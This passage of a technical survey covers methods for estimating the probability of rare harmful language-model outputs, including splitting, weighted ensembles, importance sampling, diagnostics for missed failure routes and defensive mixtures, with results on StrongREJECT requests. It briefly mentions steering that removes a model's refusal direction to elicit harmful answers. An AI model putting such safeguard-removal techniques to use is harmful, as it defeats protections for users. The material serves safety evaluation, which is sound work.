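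Bréhier and colleagues also checked that the number of paths was responsible, using a second landscape that they could adjust to have one path or two. With one path, all four scores gave similar errors. With two, horizontal position gave much larger errors than the other scores, although the probability of the event was roughly the same. The two paths were mirror images, but horizontal position gave them different scores.

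### Descendants of a few ancestors

A run can also lose a route by chance, even when the score is good. Each round discards some particles and copies others, so the final particles may all descend from a few of the original ones. Bréhier and colleagues show one run in which all 20 final particles came from two ancestors.

The size of this effect is easy to work out when the score is ideal and the algorithm replaces one particle at a time. The probability that an original particle still has descendants at the end is about

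1 / (1 + ln(1/p))

For p = 10⁻⁴, about 10% of the starting particles would have surviving descendants, or about 100 out of 1,000. For p = 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, only about five out of 100 would, so a route that began with two or three particles could easily vanish.

Losing a route in this way harms the estimate less than losing it through a bad score. With the ideal score, all particles that have just reached a threshold are about equally likely to end in the event. Replacing a route B particle with a route A particle therefore changes which route the run finds, but barely changes the expected estimate. The two-channel test with distance as the score came close to this. In that test, 97% of the successful runs used a single channel, yet the average estimates for the two channels were similar. Someone who wants to know what the failures look like would still be misled, because a single run usually shows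 only one kind.

The refresh step is supposed to restore variety. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) notes that most of the theory covers an idealised case in which every step has a new independent sample. Real refresh steps don't achieve this. In the version described above, a copy keeps everything its parent wrote before crossing the threshold. If the parent had already mentioned a source, the copy has too, and new random draws can't return it to the point where it might have written about the museum.

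Another version works on finished samples, refreshing each copy with small random changes and rejecting any that take the score below the current threshold. As the threshold rises, the samples above it may separate into groups that small changes can't connect. For example, changing an invented book into a museum date a few words at a time would probably mean passing through correct answers, which score too low. Once a route has been lost, the refresh can't recover it, however many variations it produces on the surviving routes.

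### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu apply this version to language models, using Wu and Hilton's problem of estimating how often random input strings make a chosen token the model's top prediction. Small random changes work poorly on text because replacing a single token can change the meaning abruptly. Parulekar and Liu's method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), therefore works on the model's activations just before the last normalisation and the output layer. In the models they tested, which had one, two or four layers, each particle is a list of 512 numbers.

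The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The target token becomes the top prediction when the score reaches zero. The activations at this point fully determine the prediction, so there is no unfinished text to judge.

Splitting also needs a probability distribution for the particles, and nobody has a formula for how a model's activations are distributed. Parulekar and Liu collect activations from 65,536 ordinary inputs and rescale them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They then assume that each rescaled coordinate u independently follows a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, whose density is proportional to

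(1 + u²/5)⁻³

This curve has much heavier tails than the normal distribution. Six units from the centre, its density is about 100,000 times higher. The prior, π(u), is the product of these densities over all 512 coordinates.

Each round keeps roughly the top 40% of 2,000 particles, so an event with probability 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds. The refresh step then proposes a move from u to

u + h × ∇log π(u) + √(2h) × random noise

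where h sets the step size. The gradient term pulls the particle towards more typical activations, and the noise spreads the copies out. The algorithm rejects a move if the score would fall below the threshold. Otherwise it accepts or rejects by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which keeps the particles distributed according to the prior above the threshold. It does this 900 times per particle in every round.

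Parulekar and Liu compared the results with Wu and Hilton's methods on 256 target tokens for each of eight input distributions. They used several loss functions, all of them lower for better estimates. One penalises an estimate that is too low by some factor about as much as one that is too high by the same factor, and another penalises low estimates much more. The strongest competitor was QLD, which recombines parts of activations:

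| Layers | Roughly symmetric loss, GA-AMLS | Roughly symmetric loss, QLD | Loss that punishes low estimates, GA-AMLS | Loss that punishes low estimates, QLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 67 | 670 | 8 |
| 2 | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 | 28 | 47 | 4,547 | 857 |

Splitting was usually closer to the truth, but some of its estimates were far too low. QLD tended to overestimate, which helped it under the second loss. The two importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, did much worse, with symmetric losses between 225 and 707, because they often returned zero for the rarest tokens. For the more common target tokens, QLD did better than splitting on the two-layer and four-layer models.

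The worst underestimates occurred with strings of hexadecimal digits. Parulekar and Liu attribute them to the prior, and they have some evidence. For 12 hexadecimal targets in the two-layer model, a normal prior gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11, the standard prior for one, and a prior with even heavier tails for none. Linking the tails of the different coordinates also fixed the standard prior's one bad estimate, though a single token is weak evidence.

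They did not test whether the method finds several routes. They argue that the particles were refreshed adequately because the algorithm accepted about 57% of proposed moves, as intended, and a particle's score became nearly unrelated to its earlier values within tens of moves. Both would also be true if the particles moved freely within one region and never reached another.

Separate regions may be less of a problem here than in text. Ignoring any constant terms in the last layers, the activations that give a particular token the highest logit form a single convex region, so the refresh has no gaps to cross within the event. The regions defined by the lower thresholds, which splitting reaches first, may not be convex and could have gaps.

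A route could instead be missing from the prior. The fitted prior has a single peak and treats the coordinates as independent, so if an unusual kind of input produces a small cluster of activations far from the others, the prior may give that cluster almost no probability. Splitting would then accurately estimate a probability that leaves out the route, and more particles or longer refreshing would not help. This could explain the low estimates, but Parulekar and Liu didn't check which inputs the missing probability came from.

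### Keeping a place for every group of prefixes

Liu and colleagues work with whole outputs and fixed prompts, as in the library example. Their weighted ensemble method groups prefixes into bins and keeps at least one particle in every occupied bin at each checkpoint, so it doesn't discard low-scoring prefixes outright. In their experiments, each occupied bin gets about the same number of particles, however much probability it carries.

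This rule keeps particles in every occupied bin, but it can still lose a route, because a bin can hold several. Suppose 1,000 library answers are complete except for their last sentence, and each of four bins, for harm scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, gets 250 particles. The museum answers are in the bottom bin, which carries 90% of the probability, so about three of its 250 particles discuss the museum. Route B then appears in only about 1% of runs, compared with 4% under ordinary splitting, and adds 0.0036 to the estimate when it does appear.

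If the museum answers had their own bin, each of the five bins would get 200 particles. At least one particle would end on route B in about 55% of runs, and each particle that did would add only 0.00005 to the estimate. The total estimate would usually have the right order of magnitude.

Liu and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased however one chooses the bins, and they derive a formula for its variance. Multiplied by the number of particles, a bin's contribution at a checkpoint is

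(π²/α) × (U + V)

Here π is the bin's probability and α is its share of the particles. V is the variance, within the bin, of the probability of ending in the event, and U is the average variance added by the next stretch of text. A bin contributes the most when it has high probability, few particles and a wide spread in the probability of ending in the event. The bottom bin in the example alone contributes about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than the total of 10⁻⁴ for naive sampling. If the museum answers have their own bin, they contribute about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

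To form better bins, Liu and colleagues group prefixes early in the output by the similarity of the model's internal activations, using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. At a later checkpoint they switch to the harm score, once the text is long enough for that score to be informative. This hybrid gives a share of the particles to each kind of text that the activations distinguish, including kinds that look harmless, without trying to predict which prefixes will end badly. A museum answer might well get its own bin, although k-means could merge a rare kind of text with a larger group.

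They compared several kinds of bin on the story opening for which naive sampling had given a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The results over 40 runs were:

| How the method formed bins | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Relative error of the average | Runs that returned zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 49.7% | 5.9% |
| Layer 4, average over tokens, then harm score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2% | 2.9% |
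| Layer 3 and final layer, latest token, then harm score | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.07 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Layer 3, latest token, then harm score | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3% | 8.8% |
| At random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 72.8% | 91.2% |

The relative errors aren't decisive. With the harm score alone, the average of 40 runs has a standard error of about 0.76 × 10⁻⁵, so an error of 49.7% is less than one standard error. The error with random bins is also less than one standard error, and the reference is uncertain by about 28%. The hybrids' averages have standard errors of at least a quarter of the reference, so coming within 1% of it was partly luck. Liu and colleagues also selected these three hybrids from a larger set.

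The standard deviations are better evidence. Two of the hybrids had standard deviations about a third lower than naive sampling's 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, and the other only matched it. The harm score alone had a clearly higher standard deviation, even though 97% of its final stories were toxic. That standard deviation was more than twice its average estimate. Since estimates can't be negative, a few runs with very high values must account for much of the spread.

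This pattern could arise because splitting usually misses a route and occasionally finds it, or because stories of one kind vary a lot in how early they show signs of toxicity. Liu and colleagues did not sort the toxic stories into kinds, so it is unclear which explanation applies. The prompt also seems to matter. For the story about a rhinoceros, which they used in the test with enlarged events, the estimate using the harm score alone was within 1% of the reference for the original event.

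### The comparison on StrongREJECT

Liu and colleagues then tried larger models on requests from StrongREJECT. For Llama-3.1-8B they report five runs per method, each with 1,024 samples, and reference probabilities from 10,000 naive samples. The comparison again includes twisted SMC and LMTailRisk (the steering method):

| Category | Naive reference | Twisted SMC | LMTailRisk | Weighted ensemble, harm score | Weighted ensemble, hybrid |
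|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 0.0259 | 0.0118 | 0.0179 | 0.0177 | 0.0223 |
| Hate and harassment | 0.0379 | 0.0079 | 0.0213 | 0.0206 | 0.0319 |
| Illegal goods | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0057 | 0.0040 | 0.0031 |

The hybrid was the most accurate method in every category, with errors of 14%, 16% and 26%. But these events aren't very rare. Naive sampling with 1,024 samples would find about 27 harmful answers in the disinformation category and 39 in the hate category. Compared with naive estimates, the hybrid's estimates varied about as much between runs for disinformation, somewhat more for hate, and less for illegal goods. The test therefore shows the hybrid's advantage over the other specialised methods more clearly than its advantage over naive sampling.

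All eight averages in the disinformation and hate categories are too low. Twisted SMC's average for hate is 79% below the reference, and its standard deviation across runs is only 0.0042. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap, unless the five runs happened to miss occasional very high estimates. The estimates therefore appear biased, and missed routes could be the cause.

In both categories, twisted SMC and LMTailRisk produced harmful answers less often than the target model does, whereas a collapsed proposal usually has a high hit rate. For hate, the rates were 1.2% for twisted SMC and 1.9% for LMTailRisk, compared with 3.8% for the target model. The two methods may have failed to learn a useful proposal at all. A difference in set-up between the reference and the other runs could also have lowered all eight averages.

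Liu and colleagues do not trace the underestimates to missed routes. To do so, they would have had to sort the harmful answers from the naive samples into kinds and check which kinds each method failed to produce. The naive samples contained roughly 260 harmful answers for disinformation and 380 for hate, enough to attempt this comparison.

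## Checks for a missing route and what each can see

The most direct check for a missing route is to sample from the model naively and sort the harmful answers by kind. At p = 10⁻⁴, finding each harmful answer takes about 10,000 samples, so researchers usually start with a check that takes less compute. The checks that take the least compute use only samples already drawn from the proposal, so a route absent from those samples can't affect their results.

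### Effective sample size

Importance weights can be so uneven that a handful of samples determine the whole estimate. Effective sample size (ESS) measures this. Let v be a sample's contribution to the estimate of p, which is its importance weight if the judge marks it as harmful and zero otherwise. Then

ESS = (sum of all v)² / (sum of all v²)

ESS is n when all n samples contribute equally, and close to 1 when one contribution is far larger than all the others combined. Dividing ESS by n gives the ESS rate, which lies between 0 and 1. For a proposal that can produce every harmful output, this rate approaches r/(1 + D) as the sample grows, where r is the hit rate and D is the distortion from the variance formula of Yang and colleagues. A neglected route makes D large, so with enough samples the ESS rate would be low enough to reveal it.

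With a realistic number of samples, ESS can be perfect when a route is missing. Suppose the proposal reproduces route A of the library example exactly and never takes route B. Every weight is therefore a, the probability of route A under the target model. Then

ESS = (n × a)² / (n × a²) = n

The a cancels, so ESS takes its highest possible value whether route A carries 60% of the event's probability or 1%. Xu (2026) proves this in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* and extends it to proposals that copy a route imperfectly. If the logarithm of the ratio between q and an exact copy always lies between −δ and δ, every weight lies between a × e^(−δ) and a × e^δ. The square of the average weight is at least a² × e^(−2δ), and the average squared weight is at most a² × e^(2δ), so the ESS rate is at least e^(−4δ). For δ = 0.05 this bound is 82%, however much of the event the proposal misses.

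Xu's experiments confirm this on an artificial target made of eight separate clouds of points in 16 dimensions. A sampler that copied one cloud exactly had an ESS rate between 0.98 and 1.00 in three runs while missing 87% of the probability. Normalizing flows that Xu trained by reverse KL reached only two of the eight clouds and missed 78% to 87% of the probability, but their ESS rates were between 0.91 and 0.97.

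ESS does respond once the missing route turns up. The table shows what a researcher would see with 1,000 samples from a proposal that rarely takes route B, assuming equal weights within each route:

| Route B's share of the proposal's samples | Runs with no route B answer | ESS in those runs | ESS in a run with some route B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 1,000 | 61 (with ten) |
| 0.1% | 37% | 1,000 | 6 (with one) |
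| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 (with one) |

In the top row, ESS is low in nearly every run, but the estimate is reasonably good, with a relative error of about 12%. In the bottom row, the estimate is 40% too low even though ESS is perfect in nearly every run. Choosing the proposal with the higher ESS would therefore mean choosing the worse one.

ESS can be misleading even when the sample is large. Hackett and colleagues drew a million samples from one of their lattice flows, and the ESS rate seemed to settle at about 0.7 until they included two samples with extreme weights, one of which halved it. When they calculated the rate from samples of the true distribution, it was close to zero. The flow had learned both of the field's preferred states, and the extreme weights came from the sparsely populated region between them. A proposal can therefore have a misleading ESS even if it has not collapsed.

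### Pareto k

ESS describes only the weights already drawn. A diagnostic called Pareto k tries to extrapolate from the largest of them to larger ones that haven't appeared yet. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, take the largest weights, about 95 of them in a sample of 1,000, and fit a curve called a generalized Pareto distribution. Its shape parameter k describes how slowly the tail falls away:

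- Below 0.5, the weights have a finite variance and the usual error bars make sense.
- Between 0.5 and 1, the variance is infinite but the mean is finite.
- At 1 or above, even the mean is infinite.

In their simulations, estimates remained useful up to a k of about 0.7 if they replaced the largest weights with values from the fitted curve. They recommend warning the user when k is above 0.7. A later refinement, described in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026), lowers the threshold for small samples to 1 − 1/log₁₀(n), which is 0.67 for 1,000 samples and 0.5 for 100.

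Pareto k is an improvement when the weights vary smoothly over a wide range, as is likely for long answers, whose weights are products of many token ratios. The largest weights in a modest sample may then look harmless even though the shape of the tail suggests that a larger sample would contain much larger ones.

For rare events, k should describe only the weights of harmful outputs, because only those outputs contribute to an estimate of p. Vehtari and colleagues divide their estimates by the sum of all the weights, so every sample affects their results, but an estimate of p doesn't need that division. If k included refusals, a proposal that rarely refuses could trigger a warning because of a few heavily weighted refusals, which add nothing to the estimate. A model with a length limit also has a finite number of possible outputs. If the proposal can produce all of them, the weights have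 a largest value and their variance is always finite. In that case, k can only describe how the tail behaves over the range that the samples cover.

The extrapolation fails for a missing route because the unseen weights don't continue the trend of the seen ones. In the collapsed proposal for the library question, the weights on route A are all around 0.00006, and the weight of 40 on route B can't be predicted from them. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, give an example with two separate bell curves holding 80% and 20% of the probability. An approximation that fits only one of the curves has constant weights, so k is 0, the value for a nearly perfect fit. They call k a local diagnostic for this reason.

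They also suggest detecting the second curve by estimating the forward KL divergence from the reweighted samples. This doesn't help in their own example, because constant weights make that estimate zero too.

Yao and colleagues are more optimistic about complicated problems, where an approximation that misses a peak will typically also fit badly in other ways that raise k. In a cancer classification problem with 7,129 measured features, their approximation missed one peak of a parameter's distribution, and k was 9.8. But their approximation came from a simple bell-shaped family. A flexible proposal can fit the routes it has found much better, as Xu's flows did, and then there may be no other errors to raise k.

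### Comparing the total with an independent estimate

An estimate of p from another method brings in information that the proposal's samples lack. The proposal's estimate converges to the probability of the routes it can produce, so the lost share is

1 − (proposal's estimate) / (true p)

For the proposal that never takes route B, this is 1 − 0.00006/0.0001 = 40%. The comparison doesn't require knowing what the missing answers look like.

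This check can't detect wrong proportions among routes that the proposal does produce. If the proposal takes route B 10% of the time instead of 40%, the importance weights correct the difference and the estimate of p is still right. But someone who reads the samples without their weights to learn how the model usually fails would think that misread questions (route B) are a minor problem.

Xu measures both errors together by subtracting the sampler's share of each separate region of the target distribution from the target's share, then adding up the positive differences. By this definition, the proposal that takes route B 10% of the time has a missing mass of 0.4 − 0.1 = 30%, though this doesn't lower its estimate of p. Xu built 12 samplers that reached every region, most of them in the wrong proportions. Comparing totals showed nothing missing in any of the 12 cases, although as much as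 64% of the probability was in the wrong place. ESS did much better, falling to 0.14 in the 64% case. So an independent total can reveal lost routes but may miss wrong proportions, which ESS can reveal.

The independent total also has to be accurate, because if it is too low as well, the gap shrinks or disappears. Xu used a carefully tuned form of sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) as the independent method. On the hardest target, SMC used 2.8 times as much computation as training the sampler, and its estimate of the missing share was still wrong by 11 percentage points on average.

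Naive sampling is the safest reference, but it needs enough hits to reveal the gap. A 40% shortfall is twice the standard error at about 25 hits, which takes 250,000 samples when p = 10⁻⁴. A 10% shortfall needs 400 hits and four million samples.

### Scoring real failures under the proposal

Naive hits are more informative if the researcher also calculates how probable the proposal makes each one. This takes one pass through each model per answer. Nicoli and colleagues use the idea in physics, where they combine samples from a flow with samples from the true distribution to estimate how much of that distribution the flow covers. Adapted to p, their estimate is

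covered share = (average v over the proposal's samples) × (average of q(x)/m(x) over naive hits) / (proposal's hit rate)

Suppose 40 naive hits on the library question include 24 invented sources and 16 misread questions. For the collapsed proposal, q(x)/m(x) is about 16,700 for the invented sources and 0.025 for the misread questions, so the average is about 10,000. The proposal's own estimate is 0.00006 and its hit rate is 1, which gives a covered share of 0.00006 × 10,000 = 0.6. The standard error is about 0.08, so the missing 40% is obvious. Nicoli and colleagues got an estimate of around 0.5, the correct value, for a flow that had lost one of two equally probable states.

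The individual ratios may be even more useful, because they show which answers the proposal undersamples. Here, the 16 answers with tiny ratios all misread the question, and a person who read a few of them would recognise route B.

A harmful answer from another source, such as a user report, can help in the same way. If its importance weight is far above the weights of the proposal's own samples, the proposal is under-sampling answers like it. The weight doesn't measure the total probability of those answers, because the reported answer isn't a random sample from the model. In a long answer, a few oddly chosen words could also produce an unusual weight, so one example is weak evidence of a missing route.

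### Repeated runs

When no naive hits are available, an alternative is to train the proposal several times from different starting points. Yao and colleagues recommend widely scattered starting points for finding a second peak. If two runs settle on different routes, their estimates will differ by much more than their error bars.

For the library question, suppose each training run settles on route A with probability 0.6 and route B with probability 0.4, depending on which false answer it finds first. Two runs will settle on the same route 52% of the time, five runs about 9% of the time, and ten runs about 0.6% of the time. A researcher who gets estimates of 0.00006 from some runs and 0.00004 from others, all with small error bars, knows that something is wrong.

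The calculation depends on each run having a good chance of finding either route. If each run has only a 1% chance of settling on route B, all ten runs settle on route A about 90% of the time. Runs that differ only in random seed share the same starting model, judge, score and training prompts. For example, if removing the refusal direction makes refusal-first answers very rare, they are rare at the start of every run that uses that direction.

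*Pathfinder* (2021) reports a similar limit for a statistical method that follows many optimisation paths and resamples their results by importance weight. Resampling can remove points near unimportant peaks, but it can't recover the important peaks if every path ends at an unimportant one.

Checking with a different kind of sampler makes it less likely, though still possible, that both methods miss the same route. *High-dimensional inference for the γ-ray sky with differentiable programming* (2026) fits a normalizing flow to astronomical data and warns that the flow can collapse onto one peak. It recommends checking the result with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which explores the distribution very differently, but adds that this sampler may also have trouble covering every peak. Disagreement between the two methods is therefore much stronger evidence that a peak was missed than agreement is that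 every peak was found.

### Xu's multi-start search

Xu argues that detecting a missed region should cost less than repairing the sampler. Detection needs one point in the region and an estimate of the region's size, while repair usually means training again. The resulting check assumes that the target is a smooth function of continuous variables, known up to a constant. It has three steps:

1. Start from R widely scattered points and climb uphill from each until it reaches a peak of the target density. An optimiser that uses only the slope does most of the climbing, and one that also uses the curvature finishes it. Merge points that have reached the same peak.
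2. Estimate the probability around each peak from its height and curvature, as if the peak were a bell curve. A peak that is high and broad gets more probability than one that is low or narrow. Divide by the total to get each peak's share.
3. Draw samples from the trained sampler, assign each to its nearest peak, and compare the shares.

Treating every peak as a bell curve is crude, but the estimate of missing mass depends only on the peaks' relative sizes. If the approximation makes every peak 30% too small, the error cancels when you divide by the total. Xu proves that if the error for each peak is within a fraction η of a common factor, the estimate is off by at most 2η/(1 − η).

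Xu tested the check on three 16-dimensional targets with known answers. With 256 starts, it used 2.7% as many target evaluations as training the sampler. The average error in the missing mass was about 0.001 on the two targets with 32 peaks each and 0.018 on the target with eight clouds. On the eight clouds, the error fell to 0.0001 with 1,024 starts, which used 10.4% as many evaluations as training. The SMC comparison used 70% to 282% as many evaluations as training and was slightly more accurate than the check in only one case, the eight clouds with 256 starts.

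The short running time applies to problems of this size. For a 128-dimensional version of one target, the check took 18.7% as long as training. Xu estimates that it would take as long as training at around 700 dimensions.

The check needs only samples from the sampler, not their probabilities. Xu trained two versions of a sampler whose output probabilities can't be calculated, so ESS could not be used. One version reached a single peak out of 32, and the other reached all 32 but in badly wrong proportions. Their missing masses were 57% and 56%, and the check estimated both to within one percentage point.

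### When the search itself is incomplete

The search can miss peaks too, so Xu added a self-test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. It compares the full search with one using a quarter of the starts. The total estimated probability and the number of peaks must each grow by less than 10%. Peaks that only one start reached must hold less than 5% of the probability. Xu chose these thresholds by judgement.

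Of 60 combinations of target, number of starts and random seed, 16 passed the self-test. In 15 of those, the estimated missing mass was within 0.01 of the true value. Most of the combinations that passed used 1,024 starts. Many accurate results failed the test, but this only leads to some extra searching. The results are encouraging, but one error in 16 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 30%, and the cases came from just three artificial targets.

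The self-test can only detect that a search is still finding new peaks. In one case, the small and large searches found the same four of the eight clouds, so the test had no growth to detect, yet the estimate of missing mass was off by 0.29.

Xu proves that no such method can guarantee completeness. A search evaluates the target at finitely many points and with finite precision, so one can always add a new peak far enough from those points that no recorded value changes noticeably. The new peak can carry almost all the probability. A search could rule this out only with further knowledge about the target, such as a limit on where peaks can occur.

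The number of starts sets a more practical limit. If each start has a probability c of reaching a route, R independent starts all miss it with probability (1 − c)ᴿ. With 1,024 starts, the chance of missing a route is 37% if c = 1/1,024 and 90% if c = 1/10,000. The starts will usually miss a route whose chance per start is well below 1/R, and the self-test will not detect the omission.

A route's probability under the target doesn't determine how likely a search is to find it. Xu had expected the important peaks to be easy to find, but abandoned this idea after testing a model of 13 interacting atoms with about 1,500 stable arrangements. At the highest temperature tested, about seven arrangements held 90% of the estimated probability. A search with 500 starts still captured only 3% of it on average, because the optimiser tended to reach less probable arrangements.

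### From peaks to groups of answers

Xu says that the check doesn't apply to discrete spaces, which include text. There is no slope to climb between one sentence and another, and no curvature to measure. But the comparison of shares can carry over if groups of similar harmful answers take the place of peaks. For a language model, it could work as follows:

1. Collect harmful answers from several proposals, from splitting runs and from any naive samples.
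2. Group the answers that fail in the same way. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, can do this with a standard clustering algorithm. Another language model could compare the answers instead.
3. Have a person read some answers from each group and merge or divide groups where necessary.
4. Calculate each group's share of the proposal's estimate by adding up its importance weights, and compare it with the group's share of the naive hits.

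In the library example, all 1,000 of the proposal's answers would fall into the invented-source group, while 16 of the 40 naive hits would form a separate misread-question group, a gap of 40 percentage points. Step 4 uses weighted shares to avoid a false alarm when a proposal produces both groups in the wrong proportions but the weights correct for it.

Without naive hits, the groups can still show that one sampler finds a kind of answer that another doesn't, but not how probable that kind of answer is. Parulekar and Liu likewise distinguish finding one failure from estimating its probability. In Xu's check, the curvature at a peak gives the size of the region around it. Text has no equivalent, and the target model's probability for one particular answer is little help because a route consists of an enormous number of differently worded answers, each extremely improbable.

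Grouping can also hide a missing route. An embedding model might put both kinds of false answer in one group because they give an opening date for a building in the same town. It might also divide invented sources by subject, which would make the proposal look more varied than it is. One way to reduce this risk is to sort the naive hits by q(x)/m(x) before grouping them and read the answers with the lowest ratios, since the proposal undersamples those most.

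### Estimating what nobody has seen

Once the answers are in groups, the Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much is still unseen. It divides the number of groups with only one member by the number of draws. Biologists also use it to judge what share of the animals in an area belong to species they haven't recorded yet.

Suppose 40 naive hits fall into several groups, three of which have one member each. The estimate is that 3/40, or about 7.5%, of the event's probability lies in groups that haven't appeared. If we remove each of the 40 hits in turn, its group is missing from the other 39 in exactly three cases, so about 7.5% of new hits should also belong to an unseen group. With only three singletons the estimate is imprecise, and anything from about 1.5% to 22% would be plausible.

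The estimate is valid only for the distribution that produced the draws. If the 40 hits came from a proposal, the 7.5% applies only to further samples from that proposal. The collapsed proposal for the library question might produce 1,000 false answers in one group, with no singletons. Good–Turing would then estimate that nothing is unseen. That is nearly true for the proposal but wrong by 40% for the target model. Xu's singleton test has the same limitation. Its draws are search starts, so it indicates whether more starts would find more peaks but doesn't measure how much of the target's probability is missing.

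The estimate also depends on how finely the researcher divides the answers into groups. It is 100% if every differently worded answer counts as its own group, since all 40 are then singletons, and zero if all false answers count as one group. It is therefore best to fix the grouping rules before counting.

### The cost of confirming with naive samples

If a researcher only wants to know whether the target model has a route that the proposal misses, naive hits are a way to check without any assumption about the proposal. If a missed route accounts for 10% of the event's probability, the chance that 30 naive hits include no example of it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. So if all 30 hits belong to groups that the proposal already covers, a missed route of that size is unlikely.

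At p = 10⁻⁴, 30 hits require about 300,000 naive samples. Smaller routes cost more:

| Route's share of the event's probability | Hits needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Naive samples at p = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | 60,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 290,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 3 million |

These figures apply to one given route. If an event has ten equally probable routes, 30 hits will miss at least one of them about 37% of the time.

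Liu and colleagues suggest that measuring an event with a probability around 10⁻⁵ may take about a million naive samples. That would give about ten hits, and a route that accounts for 10% of hits would be absent from all ten 35% of the time. A budget large enough to estimate the order of magnitude of p may therefore be too small to check for missing routes.

A researcher who draws 300,000 naive samples for this check can already estimate p = 10⁻⁴ to within about 18%, and so may have little need for importance sampling. The check makes more sense if one proposal serves many prompts, as in the method of Angell and colleagues. A researcher could then collect naive hits for a few prompts where harmful answers are relatively common, and use the proposal for the rest. This assumes that the proposal covers the same kinds of answer on prompts where harmful answers are rarer, which may not be true.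 Where they are rarest, as with the Phi-4 request with an estimated probability of 5.0 × 10⁻¹², no direct check is possible.

The following table compares the checks:

| Check | What it needs | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESS | The proposal's samples | Uneven weights, including wrong proportions among sampled routes | Any route absent from the samples |
| Pareto k | The proposal's samples | Signs that much larger weights will follow | Any route whose weights don't continue the observed trend |
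| Independent estimate of p | A second, accurate method | Lost probability, even if nobody knows what the missing answers look like | Wrong proportions, and losses that both methods share |
| Scoring naive hits under the proposal | Harmful answers from the target model | Lost routes, with examples | Routes absent from the naive hits |
| Repeated runs | Several separately trained proposals | Routes that only some runs find | Routes that every run misses |
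| Multi-start search (Xu) | A smooth target with known slope and curvature | Lost regions and wrong proportions | Regions that no start reaches; it doesn't work on text |
| Grouping harmful answers | Answers from several sources | Kinds of answer that one source produces and another lacks | Kinds absent from every source, or merged with another kind |
| Good–Turing | Naive hits sorted into groups | The approximate share of probability in unseen groups | What the unseen groups are; it is invalid for the target if the hits come from a proposal |
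| Thirty naive hits | About 300,000 samples at p = 10⁻⁴ | A given route with a 10% share, 96% of the time | Most routes with a share of 1% or less |

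## Mixture proposals that keep every known route

If a proposal misses a route, a researcher can draw some of the samples from another distribution that covers it, without retraining the original proposal. The result is a mixture proposal, in which each sample comes from one of several component distributions and is weighted using their combined density. Most components cover known routes. The target model can be another component, to limit the damage to the estimate from routes that nobody has found.

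### A fixed share for the target model

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed always including the target distribution as a component. An earlier textbook had called importance sampling in many dimensions risky because there was no practical way to guard against a badly chosen proposal, and his defensive mixture is such a guard. For each sample, the software picks the target model with probability α and the trained proposal s otherwise, then generates the whole answer from its pick. The probability of an answer x is

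q(x) = α m(x) + (1 − α) s(x)

This is never less than α m(x), so no importance weight m(x)/q(x) can exceed 1/α. The cap also limits the variance. The mean squared contribution of a sample is

Σ q(x) w(x)² h(x) = Σ m(x) w(x) h(x) ≤ p/α

For a rare event, this makes the estimate at worst about as accurate as naive sampling with αn samples. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.1, that means the accuracy of 100 naive samples, which is a weak guarantee when p = 10⁻⁴.

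The library question shows how much protection this gives. The collapsed proposal takes route A (the invented source) almost always and route B (the misread question) with probability 10⁻⁶. The table shows 1,000 samples for several values of α, again with equal weights within each route:

| Target model's share α | Weight on route B | Chance that route B never appears | Estimate if it appears once | True relative error |
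|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 99.9% | 0.04 | 1,265% |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 99.5% | 0.008 | 571% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 98% | 0.002 | 279% |
| 1 (naive sampling) | 1 | 96% | 0.001 | 316% |

With α = 0.1, the rare overestimate is 80 times too high instead of 400. But the typical run still contains no route B answers, because only 100 of the 1,000 samples come from the target model, which takes route B once in 25,000 answers. The typical estimate is therefore still 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is 40% too low.

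Hesterberg generally sets α between 0.1 and 0.5, with higher values for problems where the other component is less reliable. The mixture adds little error if that component is good. If s were the ideal proposal and α were 0.1, the relative error with 1,000 samples would rise from zero to about 1%.

### Mixing whole answers or single tokens

A language model offers two places to mix. The formula above mixes whole answers. Angell and colleagues instead mix the probabilities at every token, and cite Hesterberg's earlier work and Owen and Zhou (2000), in *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling*, for the idea. In their version, the probability of an answer with T tokens is a product of T mixtures:

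q(x) = [α m(x₁) + (1 − α) s(x₁)] × [α m(x₂ | x₁) + (1 − α) s(x₂ | x₁)] × …

Each bracket is at least α times the target model's probability for that token. Multiplying the T brackets gives q(x) ≥ αᵀ m(x), so the only general cap on the weight is 1/αᵀ. For 50 tokens and α = 0.1, that cap is 10⁵⁰, compared with 1/α = 10.

The difference comes from how many random choices the software makes. With whole-answer mixing, it chooses once, and the target model writes the entire answer with probability α. Token-level mixing amounts to choosing again at every token, so the target model writes all T tokens with probability αᵀ.

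How much this matters depends on where the steered model disagrees with the target model. Here is the weight of a 50-token answer on a neglected route, with α = 0.1:

| What the steered model does to the answer | No mixing | Token-level mixing | Whole-answer mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one token a million times rarer | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Makes every token 7% less probable | 38 | 26 | 8 |
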